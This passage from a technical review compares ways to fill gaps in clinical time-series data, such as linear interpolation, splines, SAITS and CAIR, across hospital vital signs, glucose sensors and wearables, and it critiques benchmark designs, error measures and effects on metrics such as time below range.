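The gap design explains more. In Poette's study, SAITS had its clearest advantage, 12%, when only breathing rate or blood pressure was missing. When all four signals were missing together, the advantage shrank to between 1% and 3%. This agrees with Giesa's account of why learned models struggle. It would also explain why the learned models had a much larger advantage on Giesa's random gaps than on Poette's. Poette's data included only one blood pressure value per hour, so random deletion could never leave another one from the same hour.

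The *models* differ too. Giesa's two main autoencoders are recurrent networks, and the recurrent network in Poette's study, BRITS, also performed worse than interpolation. Self-attention, which SAITS uses, may suit these data better than recurrence, but no study has yet reported a comparison of SAITS and interpolation on Markov-chain gaps among its main results.

The training method may have put Giesa's autoencoders at a disadvantage. The team first filled the gaps in the recordings with LOCF and treated the filled values as correct, so the networks learned to imitate LOCF wherever a value was missing. Poette's networks learned from true values, but only from random gaps, which differ from the blocks they later had to fill. A model trained on true values and realistic gaps might outperform both, but neither study tested one.

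In further tests by Huang and colleagues on Boston records, the better method depended on the signal. CAIR beat interpolation on arterial pressure under all three missingness mechanisms. It did not convincingly beat interpolation on heart rate, where interpolation was significantly better with random gaps.

### How much the test itself can change the ranking

How values are hidden during training can matter more than the choice of model. In *Unveiling the Secrets*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained eight neural networks on the PhysioNet 2012 intensive care records, varying only how they hid values. They chose which values to hide either once before training or again for each batch of recordings. They also varied whether entries that were already empty could be among those chosen.

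With new masks for each batch, SAITS reached an MAE of 0.206. With fixed masks, its error was as high as 0.274, a third more. This difference was large enough to change the models' ranking. In one set of experiments with fixed masks, CSDI (0.237) and BRITS (0.257) both beat SAITS (0.267). With changing masks, SAITS was the best of the three at 0.211. In Poette's study, SAITS and linear interpolation differed by only 3% on random gaps. Qian and colleagues did not test interpolation, so their results can't show whether a badly trained SAITS would have done worse than interpolation.

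Mean absolute error (MAE) can hide large errors. CSDI had almost the same MAE with fixed and changing masks (0.237 and 0.239), but its mean squared error was 0.30 in one case and 0.76 in the other. A few very large errors can produce this pattern, and in patient monitoring such errors are the most likely to cause harm.

A large gap between MAE and RMSE can also point to a fault in the benchmark. With 30% of the data missing, Turubayev and colleagues report an MAE of 0.08 and an RMSE of 179 for their attention model, compared with 0.11 and 3.7 for GRU-D. They suggest that the attention model makes occasional large errors. But the mean squared error can't exceed the largest error multiplied by the MAE, so these figures would require at least one error of 179²/0.08, or about 400,000, which is more than any vital sign varies on any sensible scale.

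The methods with an RMSE in the hundreds are exactly those that the team ran through existing software packages, including the simple averages. The methods whose code the team wrote or adapted have average RMSEs of 18 or less, even with 70% of the data missing. The two groups were probably scored on different scales, so their RMSEs should not be compared, and the team's conclusion that GRU-D and CSDI are much better on this measure is unsupported. The benchmark also left out linear interpolation and LOCF. Its simplest methods filled every gap with a constant such as zero or the median, which is a very weak baseline for heart rate.

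Learned models may be more useful for data recorded at a finer scale. Researchers filled gaps in measures calculated from the heartbeat, using Holter recordings (2.5 to 4 hours of ECG from a portable device) from 40 patients. SAITS had the lowest error of the seven methods tested, which included linear interpolation. Its MAE was 0.146 when the researchers hid values at random and 0.277 when the gaps followed patterns found in real recordings. All seven methods did worse on the realistic gaps. This was a small pilot, but SAITS kept its advantage on realistic gaps, whereas the learned model in Giesa's study did not.

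Toye, Celik and Kleinberg (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Missing Data Imputation Methods for Time Series Using Real-World Test Cases* that most published tests still delete values at random. A product's reported advantage over interpolation on such gaps is therefore a poor reason for a hospital to buy it.

### What hidden values cannot reveal

Every test in this section hides values that a device recorded, so researchers have to discard much of their data. To obtain recordings with no gaps in any of the five signals, Giesa and colleagues kept 41% of the patients in Boston, 31% in Bern and 43% in Berlin. They used only the longest unbroken stretch from each of these patients, which averaged about an hour and a half in Berlin.

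It is hard to guess which way this selection biases the results, because data can be missing in one setting when patients are too unwell to measure and in another when they are well enough to leave alone. On a ward, the selection probably favours patients who are lying still, but in intensive care it may favour the sickest. In Bern, 6.8% of all patients died in hospital, compared with 10.0% of those whose data Giesa's team could use. Turubayev and colleagues likewise found more missing data among survivors, perhaps because staff watch sicker patients more closely.

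The Markov chain reproduces when signals disappear and which ones disappear together, but it places the gaps without regard to the underlying values. *How Deep is your Guess?* (2024) describes the variables in clinical time series as predominantly missing not at random, with gaps that follow the way staff work. Giesa and colleagues tried to allow for this by making high values up to 3.8 times as likely to disappear, and the methods ranked much as before. That is reassuring only for the mechanism they assumed. They chose its direction and strength themselves because the records don't document why values are missing. Low values could instead be more likely to disappear, for example if a monitor loses the pulse when blood pressure is low.

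The recorded value can also be wrong. Poette and colleagues point out that blood pressures in their data may come from an arm cuff or a catheter in an artery, and the two can differ. A filled value may count as wrong because it doesn't match an artefact.

Masking tests are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. If a spline is off by 6.5 beats per minute on clean ward recordings with random gaps, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the patient is moving. But a small error on those recordings doesn't show that a method will be accurate when the patient is moving.

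None of these hospital studies counted how many episodes of low blood pressure or low oxygen saturation each method removed, or how many it falsely added. Van Rossum and colleagues recommend testing on patterns of clinical interest. A team could do this by hiding stretches of data that contain a known drop and reporting the share of those drops that appear in the filled data. Even then, the test would include only drops that occurred while the sensor was working.

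## Tests that hide known values: glucose sensors and wearables

Linear interpolation performed best in one comparison on glucose sensor data, a result that two other teams have since tried to explain or overturn. Glucose should be harder to interpolate than the slower vital signs measured on a ward, because it can rise by 100 mg/dL after a meal and fall again within a few hours.

Toye and colleagues used glucose readings from the Loop data set and heart rates from All of Us, a large US research programme. They deleted 5% to 30% of the values under each of the three missingness mechanisms and tested 12 ways of filling them in, from linear interpolation to neural networks such as GP-VAE. Linear interpolation had the lowest RMSE under every mechanism and in every demographic group, with low bias. Overall, the methods did significantly better on data missing completely at random, even though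 developers had designed many of them for the other two mechanisms.

Huang and colleagues reran this protocol on AI-READI, a collection of recordings from people with type 2 diabetes, prediabetes or neither. They tested each method on a day of glucose readings from 352 people. For MCAR, they deleted single readings independently. For MAR, they deleted whole stretches at times that depended on the wearer's recorded activity. For MNAR, they deleted stretches where glucose was below 70 or above 150 mg/dL. These are the RMSEs in mg/dL for the established methods, averaged over six deletion rates:

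| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 2.9 | 12.3 | 28.9 |
| LOCF | 6.2 | 19.8 | 34.4 |
| Hot-deck (copies from the most similar record) | 5.0 | 16.1 | 43.4 |
| MICE | 3.3 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Mean of the recording | 28.6 | 28.8 | 54.9 |
| GP-VAE | 26.5 | 40.5 | 70.4 |
| M-RNN | 44.4 | 44.3 | 64.6 |

Interpolation's error is ten times as large in the last column as in the first, but the columns differ in gap length as well as mechanism. The gaps are mostly single readings in the first column and whole stretches in the last. To isolate the effect of the mechanism, a team would have to compare these stretches with randomly placed ones of the same length.

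The MNAR test also assumes a pattern of sensor failure that nobody has shown in real sensors. Its upper limit of 150 mg/dL is only 18 mg/dL above the average in the training data, so it mostly simulates a sensor that drops out whenever glucose is moderately high.

### Do averages favour the straight line?

In *The Stationarity Bias*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) object to the way such tests average their errors. Glucose is fairly stable for most of the day, so randomly placed gaps mostly fall in stable stretches, where a simple method does well. The few gaps that cover a meal or a low have little influence on the average. The team therefore tested stable periods, meals and lows separately, comparing interpolation with SAITS and seven other neural networks. They used data from a trial in 102 children under six with type 1 diabetes, and from a simulator that the US regulator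 accepts for preclinical tests of automated insulin pumps.

To test stable periods, the team hid half-hour windows in which glucose stayed between 70 and 140 mg/dL and varied by less than 25 mg/dL. They excluded windows with a meal or mealtime insulin dose during the window or in the hour before it. With 30% of the children's readings hidden, interpolation had an RMSE of 2.75 mg/dL, compared with 5.65 for LOCF and 6.10 for SAITS. SAITS had added small fluctuations that were not in the recordings.

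This result arose largely because the team selected windows where glucose hardly changed, and a straight line is bound to fit those. An extra error of 3 mg/dL would rarely change a treatment decision, although the false fluctuations could inflate a measure of glucose variability.

For the meals, the team hid three and a half to four hours around the highest reading after eating. The results below are for one hidden peak. DTW is a measure of difference in shape, and lower values are better for both measures:

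| Test data and SAITS training | RMSE, line | RMSE, SAITS | DTW, line | DTW, SAITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children; trained on records with short gaps interpolated | 57.6 | 52.2 | 241 | 186 |
| Children; trained on records with gaps left in | 57.6 | 48.6 | 241 | 155 |
| Simulated adults | 53.1 | 55.2 | 229 | 183 |

### Comparing shapes with dynamic time warping

RMSE compares each filled value with the true value at the same moment. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) instead allows one curve to stretch or shrink in time before the comparison. It pairs the points of the two curves in order, and may pair one point with several. Among all such pairings, it finds the one with the smallest total difference. If y_i is the true value at step i and ŷ_j is the fill at step j, the usual calculation builds up this total step by step:

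D(i, j) = |y_i − ŷ_j| + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

The value of D at the end of both curves is the DTW distance. Suppose that a glucose peak lasts for a single reading. One fill shows the peak five minutes early, and the other is flat:

| Reading | True value | Early peak | Flat fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| 3 | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
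| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The early peak has an RMSE of 38 and the flat fill has 27, because the early peak produces two errors of 60 and the flat fill produces one. DTW pairs the two peaks, so its distance is 0 for the early peak and 60 for the flat fill. The DTW ranking is more useful for checking whether a peak occurred. But unless the analyst limits how far the curves can shift, a peak two hours late can also score well, which would matter to anyone working out which meal or insulin dose caused it.

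The SAITS results hardly support the "RMSE Mirage" described by Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues, in which RMSE does not show that a curve has lost its shape. In the children's data, SAITS had both the lower RMSE and the lower DTW distance. Its advantage was larger on DTW (22% to 35%, against 9% to 16% for RMSE), but anyone who looked only at RMSE would still have chosen SAITS. The two measures ranked the methods differently only in the simulated adults with one hidden peak.

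The same figures make it possible to check how strongly an average favours the line. Suppose that a share q of the hidden readings lies in long meal gaps and the rest in stable half-hours. With the errors from the first row of the meal table and from the stable test, the mean squared errors are

line: q × 57.56² + (1 − q) × 2.75²

SAITS: q × 52.17² + (1 − q) × 6.10²

SAITS has the lower total once q exceeds 5%. Squaring gives large errors so much weight that those at meals largely determine RMSE, even when meals are rare. The mean absolute relative difference (MARD) instead averages the errors as percentages of the true values. Interpolation's MARD was 1.97% in stable periods and 26.67% at meals, compared with 3.95% and 22.67% for SAITS, so SAITS has the lower overall MARD only if at least a third of the hidden readings lie in meal gaps. The bias towards stable periods is therefore a serious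 problem for averages of absolute or relative errors, but a much smaller one for RMSE, which Toye's team used for its ranking.

The argument also doesn't explain Toye's MNAR result if the deletions resembled those in Huang's rerun, which removed only high and low stretches. A simpler explanation is that scattered deletions rarely remove a whole peak. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues found that interpolation did better on average for gaps of only one to two hours, even around meals. They suggest this is because such gaps seldom contain a peak. The readings on either side of a short gap may also be well up the slopes of a peak, so the interpolated line passes closer to the top.

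### How much of a peak or a low comes back

SAITS estimated glucose at meals slightly better than linear interpolation did, but its values were still far from the true curve. In the simulated adults with three hidden peaks, the true readings in the gaps averaged 177 mg/dL, compared with 141 for SAITS and 135 for interpolation. The SAITS values also varied far too little, with a standard deviation of 26 mg/dL against 62 for the true readings, so a clinician would see a modest rise instead of a steep one.

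The low-glucose test used only simulated patients. The simulated patient announced a meal 20% to 30% larger than the one eaten, so the pump gave too much insulin. Two and a half hours after the meal, the background insulin dropped by 95% for four hours, as it might if the patient intervened. The team then hid the hour around the lowest readings:

| | True values | Linear interpolation | SAITS |
|---|---|---|---|
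| Average in the gap (mg/dL) | 83.2 | 108.7 | 97.3 |
| Bias (mg/dL) | – | +25.6 | +14.1 |
| RMSE (mg/dL) | – | 33.8 | 23.3 |

SAITS also did better at every other gap length from 30 minutes to two hours, but its fills are still a poor basis for ruling out hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose below 70 mg/dL. Fills that average 14 mg/dL too high can make a true value of 60 mg/dL look normal. The test also covered only one cause of low glucose, simulated with equations, so it provides no evidence about lows after exercise or alcohol.

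### Unequal information and partly interpolated reference values

Besides the glucose readings, SAITS received the time of day, a marker for each meal, and the doses of mealtime and background insulin, while linear interpolation used only two glucose readings. SAITS's better results at meals and lows may therefore come from the extra data, the model or both.

Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues suspect that the networks made little use of the meal and insulin records and treated them largely as noise. Running SAITS again without the records would test this. Results from Huang's team suggest that the records may matter. SAITS had no meal or insulin data in their study, and it did worse than interpolation when they hid stretches after meals, with an RMSE of 21.3 mg/dL against 17.0. But their participants did not have type 1 diabetes, and the two teams placed their gaps differently, so the missing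 records are only one possible explanation.

The reference values in the children's data are another weakness. Before the test, the team had filled gaps of up to 30 minutes by linear interpolation, and it treated the filled values as true. This gave interpolation an unfair advantage whenever a hidden stretch included those values. SAITS's better score at meals is therefore more convincing, and interpolation's better score in stable periods is slightly less convincing.

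Training on interpolated data may also have made SAITS produce flatter curves. Its RMSE at meals was 52.2 after training on the partly interpolated records and 48.6 after training on records with the gaps left in. In the stable test, training on the partly interpolated records gave the lower RMSE, 6.1 compared with 8.6. The team had also added artificial gaps only to the partly interpolated training set, which could have contributed to the difference.

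The study recommends learned models for closed-loop control, in which software sets the insulin dose from the sensor readings, but it did not test filled data with such a controller. A controller would need gaps filled in real time, so neither linear interpolation nor SAITS could work as it did in the test. The results are more relevant to someone who adjusts a pump's settings from last week's data. *Management insulin dosing for diabetes using a partially observable Markov decision process* compares the dosing decisions that follow from complete and filled records.

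### CAIR: a learned first draft and a wide range of training gaps

Huang and colleagues designed CAIR in response to Toye's result. They blame the failure of earlier networks on their training, which typically hides scattered values. CAIR fills a gap in two stages:

1. A recurrent network reads the recording in both directions and predicts a smooth *base curve*. Because this network is trained, the base curve need not be a straight line between the two end readings.
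2. A transformer receives the base curve, the time of day and any companion signals, and predicts a correction to add to the curve. It repeats this step so that training and use both involve three passes, each starting from the previous estimate.

During training, the software hides about 20% of the readings, some as single points and some in longer blocks. The loss includes the errors of all three passes, with the most weight on the last, and the error of the base curve. When the loss left out the base-curve error, the model's average RMSE over the three mechanisms rose from 12.2 to 14.9 mg/dL, slightly worse than the 14.7 for linear interpolation.

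In the rerun of Toye's protocol, CAIR had an RMSE of 2.7 mg/dL under MCAR, 10.3 under MAR and 23.5 under MNAR. These errors are 9%, 16% and 19% below those of linear interpolation. CAIR did better than the line in every study group, from healthy people to those on insulin. However, the only other neural networks in this part of the study were GP-VAE and M-RNN, which did very badly. SAITS and BRITS appeared in a separate test with a single gap of fixed length (RMSE in mg/dL):

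| Method | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIR | 2.84 | 5.03 | 6.66 | 8.23 |
| Akima curve | 2.76 | 5.01 | 6.87 | 8.61 |
| PCHIP curve | 2.84 | 5.14 | 6.92 | 8.58 |
| Linear interpolation | 3.20 | 5.64 | 7.45 | 9.09 |
| SAITS | 4.60 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 11.79 |
| BRITS | 6.25 | 9.42 | 11.67 | 13.33 |

Akima and PCHIP are splines that calculate the slopes at the ends of a gap in a way that limits overshoot. They need no training, yet they achieve most of CAIR's improvement over linear interpolation. Averaged over the four gap lengths, CAIR improves on the straight line by 0.65 mg/dL, and Akima improves on it by 0.53. A clinic that wants better fills for gaps of up to an hour could switch from linear interpolation to one of these splines. The team did not run either spline in the MNAR test, so CAIR's 19% margin over the straight line there may not hold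 against the best simple method.

CAIR's gains were larger in long gaps. When the team hid blocks of readings during sleep, CAIR's RMSE was 24.9 mg/dL, compared with 29.3 for linear interpolation and 36.7 for Akima interpolation. After meals, CAIR's RMSE was 15.3, compared with 17.0 for linear interpolation. Linear interpolation was slightly better on stretches where glucose was steadily rising or falling.

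Even CAIR could not restore a large hidden peak. In the hardest example Huang and colleagues show, glucose reached 354 mg/dL during the gap, but CAIR's fill reached only 215 and linear interpolation only 176. The team calls undershooting the safe direction of error because an invented peak could prompt unnecessary treatment. That is reasonable for high glucose if the alternative is an unneeded dose of insulin, but not for low glucose, where a fill that stays above the true value hides the event that needs attention.

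### The wrong training gaps can make the same model worse than a line

The clearest evidence for Huang's explanation comes from arterial pressure in intensive care. The team trained the same network twice on the same pressure recordings and changed only the gaps. One version practised on the mixture of points and blocks, and the other on patterns designed for glucose, such as gaps after meals. The RMSEs are in mmHg:

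| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 4.40 | 9.23 | 11.85 |
| CAIR, mixed training gaps | 4.30 | 8.60 | 11.42 |
| CAIR, training gaps designed for glucose | 5.47 | 8.74 | 12.10 |

With the glucose gap patterns, CAIR was less accurate than linear interpolation both when values were missing completely at random (MCAR) and when they were missing not at random (MNAR). A hospital that retrains a purchased model on a different signal would therefore also need to replace the gaps used in training. Even with the mixed gaps, CAIR was never more than 0.7 mmHg more accurate than interpolation, a difference too small to affect treatment.

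Choosing a model by its average score can cause a similar problem. Huang and colleagues trained another version of CAIR and selected it for its average error over five kinds of glucose gap, including the long sleep blocks. That average fell from 14.6 to 13.8 mg/dL, but the mean RMSE on gaps of 15 to 60 minutes rose from 5.7 to 8.0, compared with 6.3 for linear interpolation. The long gaps dominated the average and hid poor performance on short ones. This is the reverse of the bias that Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues describe, and it fits the calculation above, in which a few long meal gaps were enough to determine the RMSE.

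### Time in range, and why predicting death did not separate the fills

Clinicians often judge glucose control by *time in range*, the share of time that readings spend within a target band, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL. Huang and colleagues measured how well each fill preserves summaries of this kind. If g is the summary, x the true recording, x̂ the filled one and x_mean the same recording with its gaps filled by the mean, the recovery ratio is

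R = 1 − |g(x̂) − g(x)| / |g(x_mean) − g(x)|

Suppose a person spent 70% of the day in range. If filling with the mean gives 80% and another method gives 74%, their errors are 10 and 4 percentage points, so the second method's ratio is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A perfect fill scores 1, and a fill only as accurate as the mean scores 0.

For glucose under MNAR, CAIR recovered 0.44 of the time in range and interpolation 0.36. The difference was much larger for arterial pressure, where the team counted time within, above and below the normal band:

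| Method (arterial pressure, MNAR) | RMSE (mmHg) | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CAIR | 11.4 | 0.64 |
| Linear interpolation | 11.9 | 0.14 |
| k-nearest neighbours (average of five similar records) | 12.7 | 0.65 |
| GP-VAE | 17.9 | 0.64 |
| M-RNN | 18.4 | 0.64 |

Two methods with almost the same RMSE can give very different summaries. Linear interpolation between two normal pressures adds no time above or below the normal range. Values borrowed from similar patients can fall outside that range, even though they follow this patient's pressure less closely.

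The last two rows show that the ratio can mislead. The nearly constant fills of GP-VAE and M-RNN scored as well as CAIR's. A constant can give roughly the right amount of time beyond a limit without showing when that time occurred. The ratio can also exaggerate small differences. Under MCAR, interpolation scored −0.31, meaning its error was 1.31 times that of the mean fill. If the mean fill were off by one percentage point, interpolation would be off by 1.3, and neither error would matter.

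Huang and colleagues also tested whether better fills help predict death in hospital. They trained a small neural network on arterial pressure alone, with 30% of the readings deleted. In the MCAR test, the AUROC was 0.679 with complete recordings, 0.688 with CAIR's fills, 0.692 with interpolation and 0.677 with the mean fill. In the MNAR test, all five fills, including the mean fill, scored slightly higher than the complete recordings.

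The team attributes this result to interpolation removing noise, which helps a weak classifier. Chance is at least as plausible, since the test covered only about 1,200 cases and the scores differed by no more than 0.015. Either way, the outcome, like delirium in Giesa's study, is too hard to predict for this test to show which filling method comes closest to the true values.

### Heart rate and other signals from wearables

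CAIR beat linear interpolation on heart rate and breathing rate only when it also received companion signals. For a 45-minute gap in breathing rate, for example, its RMSE was 4.5 breaths per minute without these signals and 2.6 with them, compared with 3.3 for linear interpolation. Companion signals made no difference for glucose.

An earlier study found a similar division between signals. Jungo, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Learning for Wearable-Based Applications in the Case of Missing Data*, trained a very small transformer on a week of data from 28 people who wore a sensor on the upper arm. These are the MAEs on the study's standardised scale:

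| Signal | Linear interpolation | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Breathing rate | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Skin temperature | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Air pressure | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The transformer did better than linear interpolation on signals that change quickly, but worse on those that drift slowly. For breathing rate, even filling gaps with the overall mean (0.76) beat linear interpolation. The minute-by-minute values are so noisy that a single odd reading at the edge of a gap can pull the whole interpolated line away from the usual level.

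Which method did better depended on the gap length and the error measure. In short gaps, linear interpolation had the lower MAE (0.49 against 0.61), while the transformer was clearly better in long gaps. Jungo and colleagues also credit the transformer with the lowest error in medium gaps, which is true of RMSE (0.76 against 0.91) but not of MAE, where linear interpolation was slightly lower (0.47 against 0.49). The transformer avoided large errors there but was not closer on average.

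Gupta and Maleshkova (2025), in *Evaluating Imputation Techniques for Short-Term Gaps in Heart Rate Data*, argue that measures such as RMSE and MAE do not capture the statistical structure of a signal. They compared four methods that do not use neural networks on two data sets, covering 45 people with diabetes, prediabetes or neither. Linear interpolation had the lowest RMSE throughout, at 10 to 11 beats per minute for five-minute gaps and 12 to 13 for 15-minute gaps. Those errors are large for such short gaps. Van Rossum and colleagues found a median error of 0.9 beats per minute for five-minute gaps on a surgical ward, though their recordings were smoothed and the patients were mostly resting.

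Gupta and Maleshkova then compared the distribution of the filled values with that of the true ones, using two measures. Cohen's distance is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In one data set, linear interpolation scored best on one measure and PCHIP interpolation on the other, and in the second data set these results were reversed. Even the best Jensen–Shannon distances were close to 0.8, so no method reproduced the real distribution.

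The criticism of RMSE is sound, but comparing distributions ignores the order of the values. If heart rate went from 80 to 120 and back to 80, a fill of 120, 80 and 80 would have exactly the right distribution but put the peak in the wrong place. Distribution measures are useful for checking whether a method flattens the signal, but they would need to be paired with a measure of timing.

Much larger models now clearly outperform other methods on wearable data. *OpenMHC* (2026) is a benchmark built on minute-by-minute recordings from the My Heart Counts app. On its leaderboard, the foundation model LSM-2 reduces error by 61% compared with LOCF, linear interpolation by 22%, and BRITS by 7%. Three other neural networks do worse than LOCF.

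The overall figure of 61% overstates LSM-2's performance on vital signs because it includes ten channels for types of workout and two for sleep, where the model reduces the error by 90% or more. For heart rate and energy use, LSM-2 reduces the error by 31% and interpolation reduces it by 10%, so LSM-2's error is about 24% lower than interpolation's. The difference is somewhat larger in gaps that coincide with sleep, workouts or intense activity, where LSM-2 still reduces the error by 30% but interpolation is no better than repeating the last value.

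### Choosing by gap length, signal state and companion signals

Someone filling a real gap knows how long it lasted and which other signals kept recording, but it is harder to tell what the missing signal was doing. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues propose software that uses interpolation when glucose is stable and a neural network when it is changing, with a slope of 0.6 mg/dL per minute as the dividing line. In their tests, they used the hidden readings to classify each stretch as stable or changing. In use, the software would have only the visible readings, which can look the same whether glucose stayed stable during the gap or changed after a large meal.

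Gap length is therefore a safer basis for a first decision. According to Huang and colleagues, standard software for glucose data interpolates only gaps shorter than 30 to 45 minutes and splits the recording at longer ones. *Presenting DiaData for Research on Type 1 Diabetes* (2025), which describes a large collection of glucose recordings, reports that most gaps last no more than half an hour and recommends removing those of four hours or more. Many daytime gaps fell between these limits in the trial data that Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues used to model realistic gaps. They lasted about two hours because a new sensor needs that long to warm up.

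For retrospective filling, the tests support these choices:

| Gap and available information | Method with the lowest error | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, up to 30 minutes | Akima curve, with CAIR almost level | About 0.5 mg/dL over the line |
| Glucose, 45 to 60 minutes | CAIR | Less than 1 mg/dL over the line |
| Glucose, known to be stable | Linear interpolation | About 3 mg/dL over SAITS |
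| Glucose, about four hours around a meal, with meal and insulin records | SAITS, in children with type 1 diabetes | 5 to 9 mg/dL over the line, with errors still near 50 |
| Heart or breathing rate, up to an hour, no companion signals | A simple method such as linear interpolation | CAIR was worse at every length |
| Heart or breathing rate, up to an hour, with companion signals | CAIR | 15% to 34% below the best simple method |
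| Skin temperature | Linear interpolation | MAE about 28% below the transformer's |

The choice of method makes little difference in the first two rows and more in the meal row. But whichever method fills the gap, an error near 50 mg/dL is too large to show how a particular meal affected a particular patient.

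## Studies that follow a filled gap to a clinical metric or decision

A small error in a filled glucose value can affect treatment more than a large one. Filling in 71 mg/dL when the true value is 69 misses a low reading, but if the filled value is 120 and the true value is 170, both are within the usual target range. A few studies have therefore measured how filled gaps change the summary a clinician reads or the treatment a program recommends, as well as the reconstruction error.

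### Time in range, time below range and the 4% limit

Clinicians who review two weeks of glucose data look mostly at time in range and *time below range*, the share of readings under 70 mg/dL. *Using continuous glucose monitoring data in daily clinical practice* recommends more than 70% of readings in range and less than 4% below it. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 4,032 readings in 14 days, so the 4% limit is about 161 readings, or about 13 and a half hours.

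Suppose a patient's sensor has a single two-hour gap, which is 24 readings, and 150 of the 4,008 recorded readings are low. The table shows time below range for two possible gaps:

| What happened in the gap | True value | Gap left out | Linear interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 mg/dL before and 85 after, with 20 lost readings below 70 | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 62 mg/dL before and 66 after, but a glass of juice kept 20 lost readings above 70 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

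In the first case, interpolation misses a long period of low glucose, so the patient appears to be within the limit. In the second, it turns 20 minutes of low glucose into two hours, and a clinician might cut the insulin dose unnecessarily.

The same arithmetic works for any gap. Let f be the share of readings that are missing, V the share of the recorded readings that are low, and H the share of the missing readings that were really low. Then

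true time below range = (1 − f)V + fH

Suppose a gap covers a fraction f of the record, and the share of low values is V in the observed data and H in the missing data. Leaving the gap out gives an overall share of V, which is wrong by f(V − H). If a share F of the filled values is low, filling the gap gives an error of f(F − H). Filling is therefore better than leaving the gap out only if F is closer to H than V is. How closely the fill follows the true curve affects this error only by changing F.

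### Two weeks of glucose data with 30% missing

*Consequences of Data Loss on Clinical Decision-Making in Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (2024), the Dutch study of FreeStyle Libre users, measured how often lost data would change a clinician's judgement. The team joined complete days from 84 patients into 798 recordings of 28 days and cut these into shorter ones. They deleted 5% to 50% of the readings, matching the gap lengths and times of day of real losses, and recalculated each metric. The paper describes no filling of these gaps, so the study tested metrics calculated from the remaining readings alone.

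The team counted how many recordings crossed a clinical target because of the loss. They also asked two diabetes nurses and a technical physician, in separate interviews, how large a change would probably lead them to alter treatment, and used the strictest answer for each metric. For time below range, when it started between 0% and 4%, that was one percentage point. These are the results for 14 days with 30% of the readings missing:

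| Metric | Target | Crossed the target | Changed enough to alter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL | Under 4% | 29 of 786 (3.7%) | 28 of 786 (3.6%) |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | Under 1% | 28 of 522 (5.4%) | 1 of 522 (0.2%) |
| Time in range | Over 70% | 17 of 798 (2.1%) | None |

(The paper prints the 28 of 786 as 5.0%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong.)

Time below range was the least reliable metric, and its errors were concentrated in the patients with the lowest average glucose. In that group, 25 of 260 recordings (9.6%) changed enough to alter treatment. These patients spend more time near 70 mg/dL, so clinicians need the metric most for them. The team supports the usual requirement of at least 70% of readings over 14 days, but recommends that less than 10% be missing for this group. With only seven days of data and half the readings missing, 20% of all recordings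 changed enough to alter treatment.

In 32 of the 522 recordings that contained readings below 54 mg/dL, every one of those readings disappeared. The team considers this harmless because the readings originally made up a share well under the 1% target, typically 0.07%. But this data set has one reading every 15 minutes, so 0.07% of two weeks is a single reading. Losing it barely changes the percentage, but a patient who had one severe low in the night might well want their doctor to know.

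The deletions depended on the time of day and not on glucose, so the study can't show what happens when low glucose makes a gap more likely. The experts judged each metric on its own, whereas in practice clinicians review the metrics together and again at the next visit, which gives them a chance to catch a mistake.

### The case for leaving gaps out

Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of CGM Metrics*, compared leaving gaps out with five ways of filling them. They deleted 5% to 50% of the readings from 933 two-week recordings of 468 people with diabetes, as scattered points, segments or larger blocks. The five methods were linear interpolation, the mean, a PCHIP curve, temporal alignment imputation and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

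In *Benchmarking ResNet for Short-Term Hypoglycemia Classification with DiaData* (2025), no method fully made up for heavy data loss. Simple removal and temporal alignment did better than the other methods in certain scenarios. When data were missing completely at random, removal was among the best methods, along with random forest, PCHIP and linear interpolation. These results do not show that removal is usually best, but if a clinic can do as well by leaving gaps unfilled, it has little reason to add estimated readings to a patient's record. The comparison did not include a deep neural network such as SAITS.

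The equation above shows why removal can work so well. Suppose that 30% of a patient's readings are missing by chance, and that 5% of both the recorded and the missing readings are low. Leaving the gaps out gives the correct 5%. If the gaps last several hours, most will begin and end at normal glucose, so linear interpolation will put few low values inside them. If only 1% of the filled values are low, the reported figure is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8%, and the patient appears to meet the target. A generative model that produced low values at the right rate would avoid this error, but on average it would give the same 5% as removal.

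Millard and colleagues warn that their software's simple fills can make standard errors too small in later analyses, so that results look more precise than they are. They suggest running every analysis both with and without filling and publishing all the results. When the software calculates how much glucose varies from moment to moment, it leaves out the jump from a measured stretch to a filled one.

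Clinical trials have different rules for filling gaps. Allen, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Share plus*, plan not to interpolate gaps longer than 20 minutes because doing so might bias the results. They will instead use multiple imputation, which fills the gaps several times, analyses each version and combines the results. *Glycaemic Changes After Semaglutide Discontinuation in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes* interpolated gaps of up to an hour and discarded any day with more than 20% of its readings missing. Two trials could therefore report different times in range from the same sensor data.

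How much missing data is acceptable also depends on the yardstick. The Dutch team accepted 30%, while Cichosz and colleagues found that accurate metrics needed at least 80% of the data. They defined accurate as a coefficient of determination (R²) above 0.95, where

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average patient)

An R² of 0.95 allows a typical error of √0.05, or about 22%, of the standard deviation across patients. If that standard deviation is three percentage points for time below range, the typical error is about 0.7 points, enough to turn 4.3% into 3.6%. An error of this size can put individual patients on the wrong side of a limit even when agreement across the group is excellent.

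### When the missing hours differ from the recorded ones

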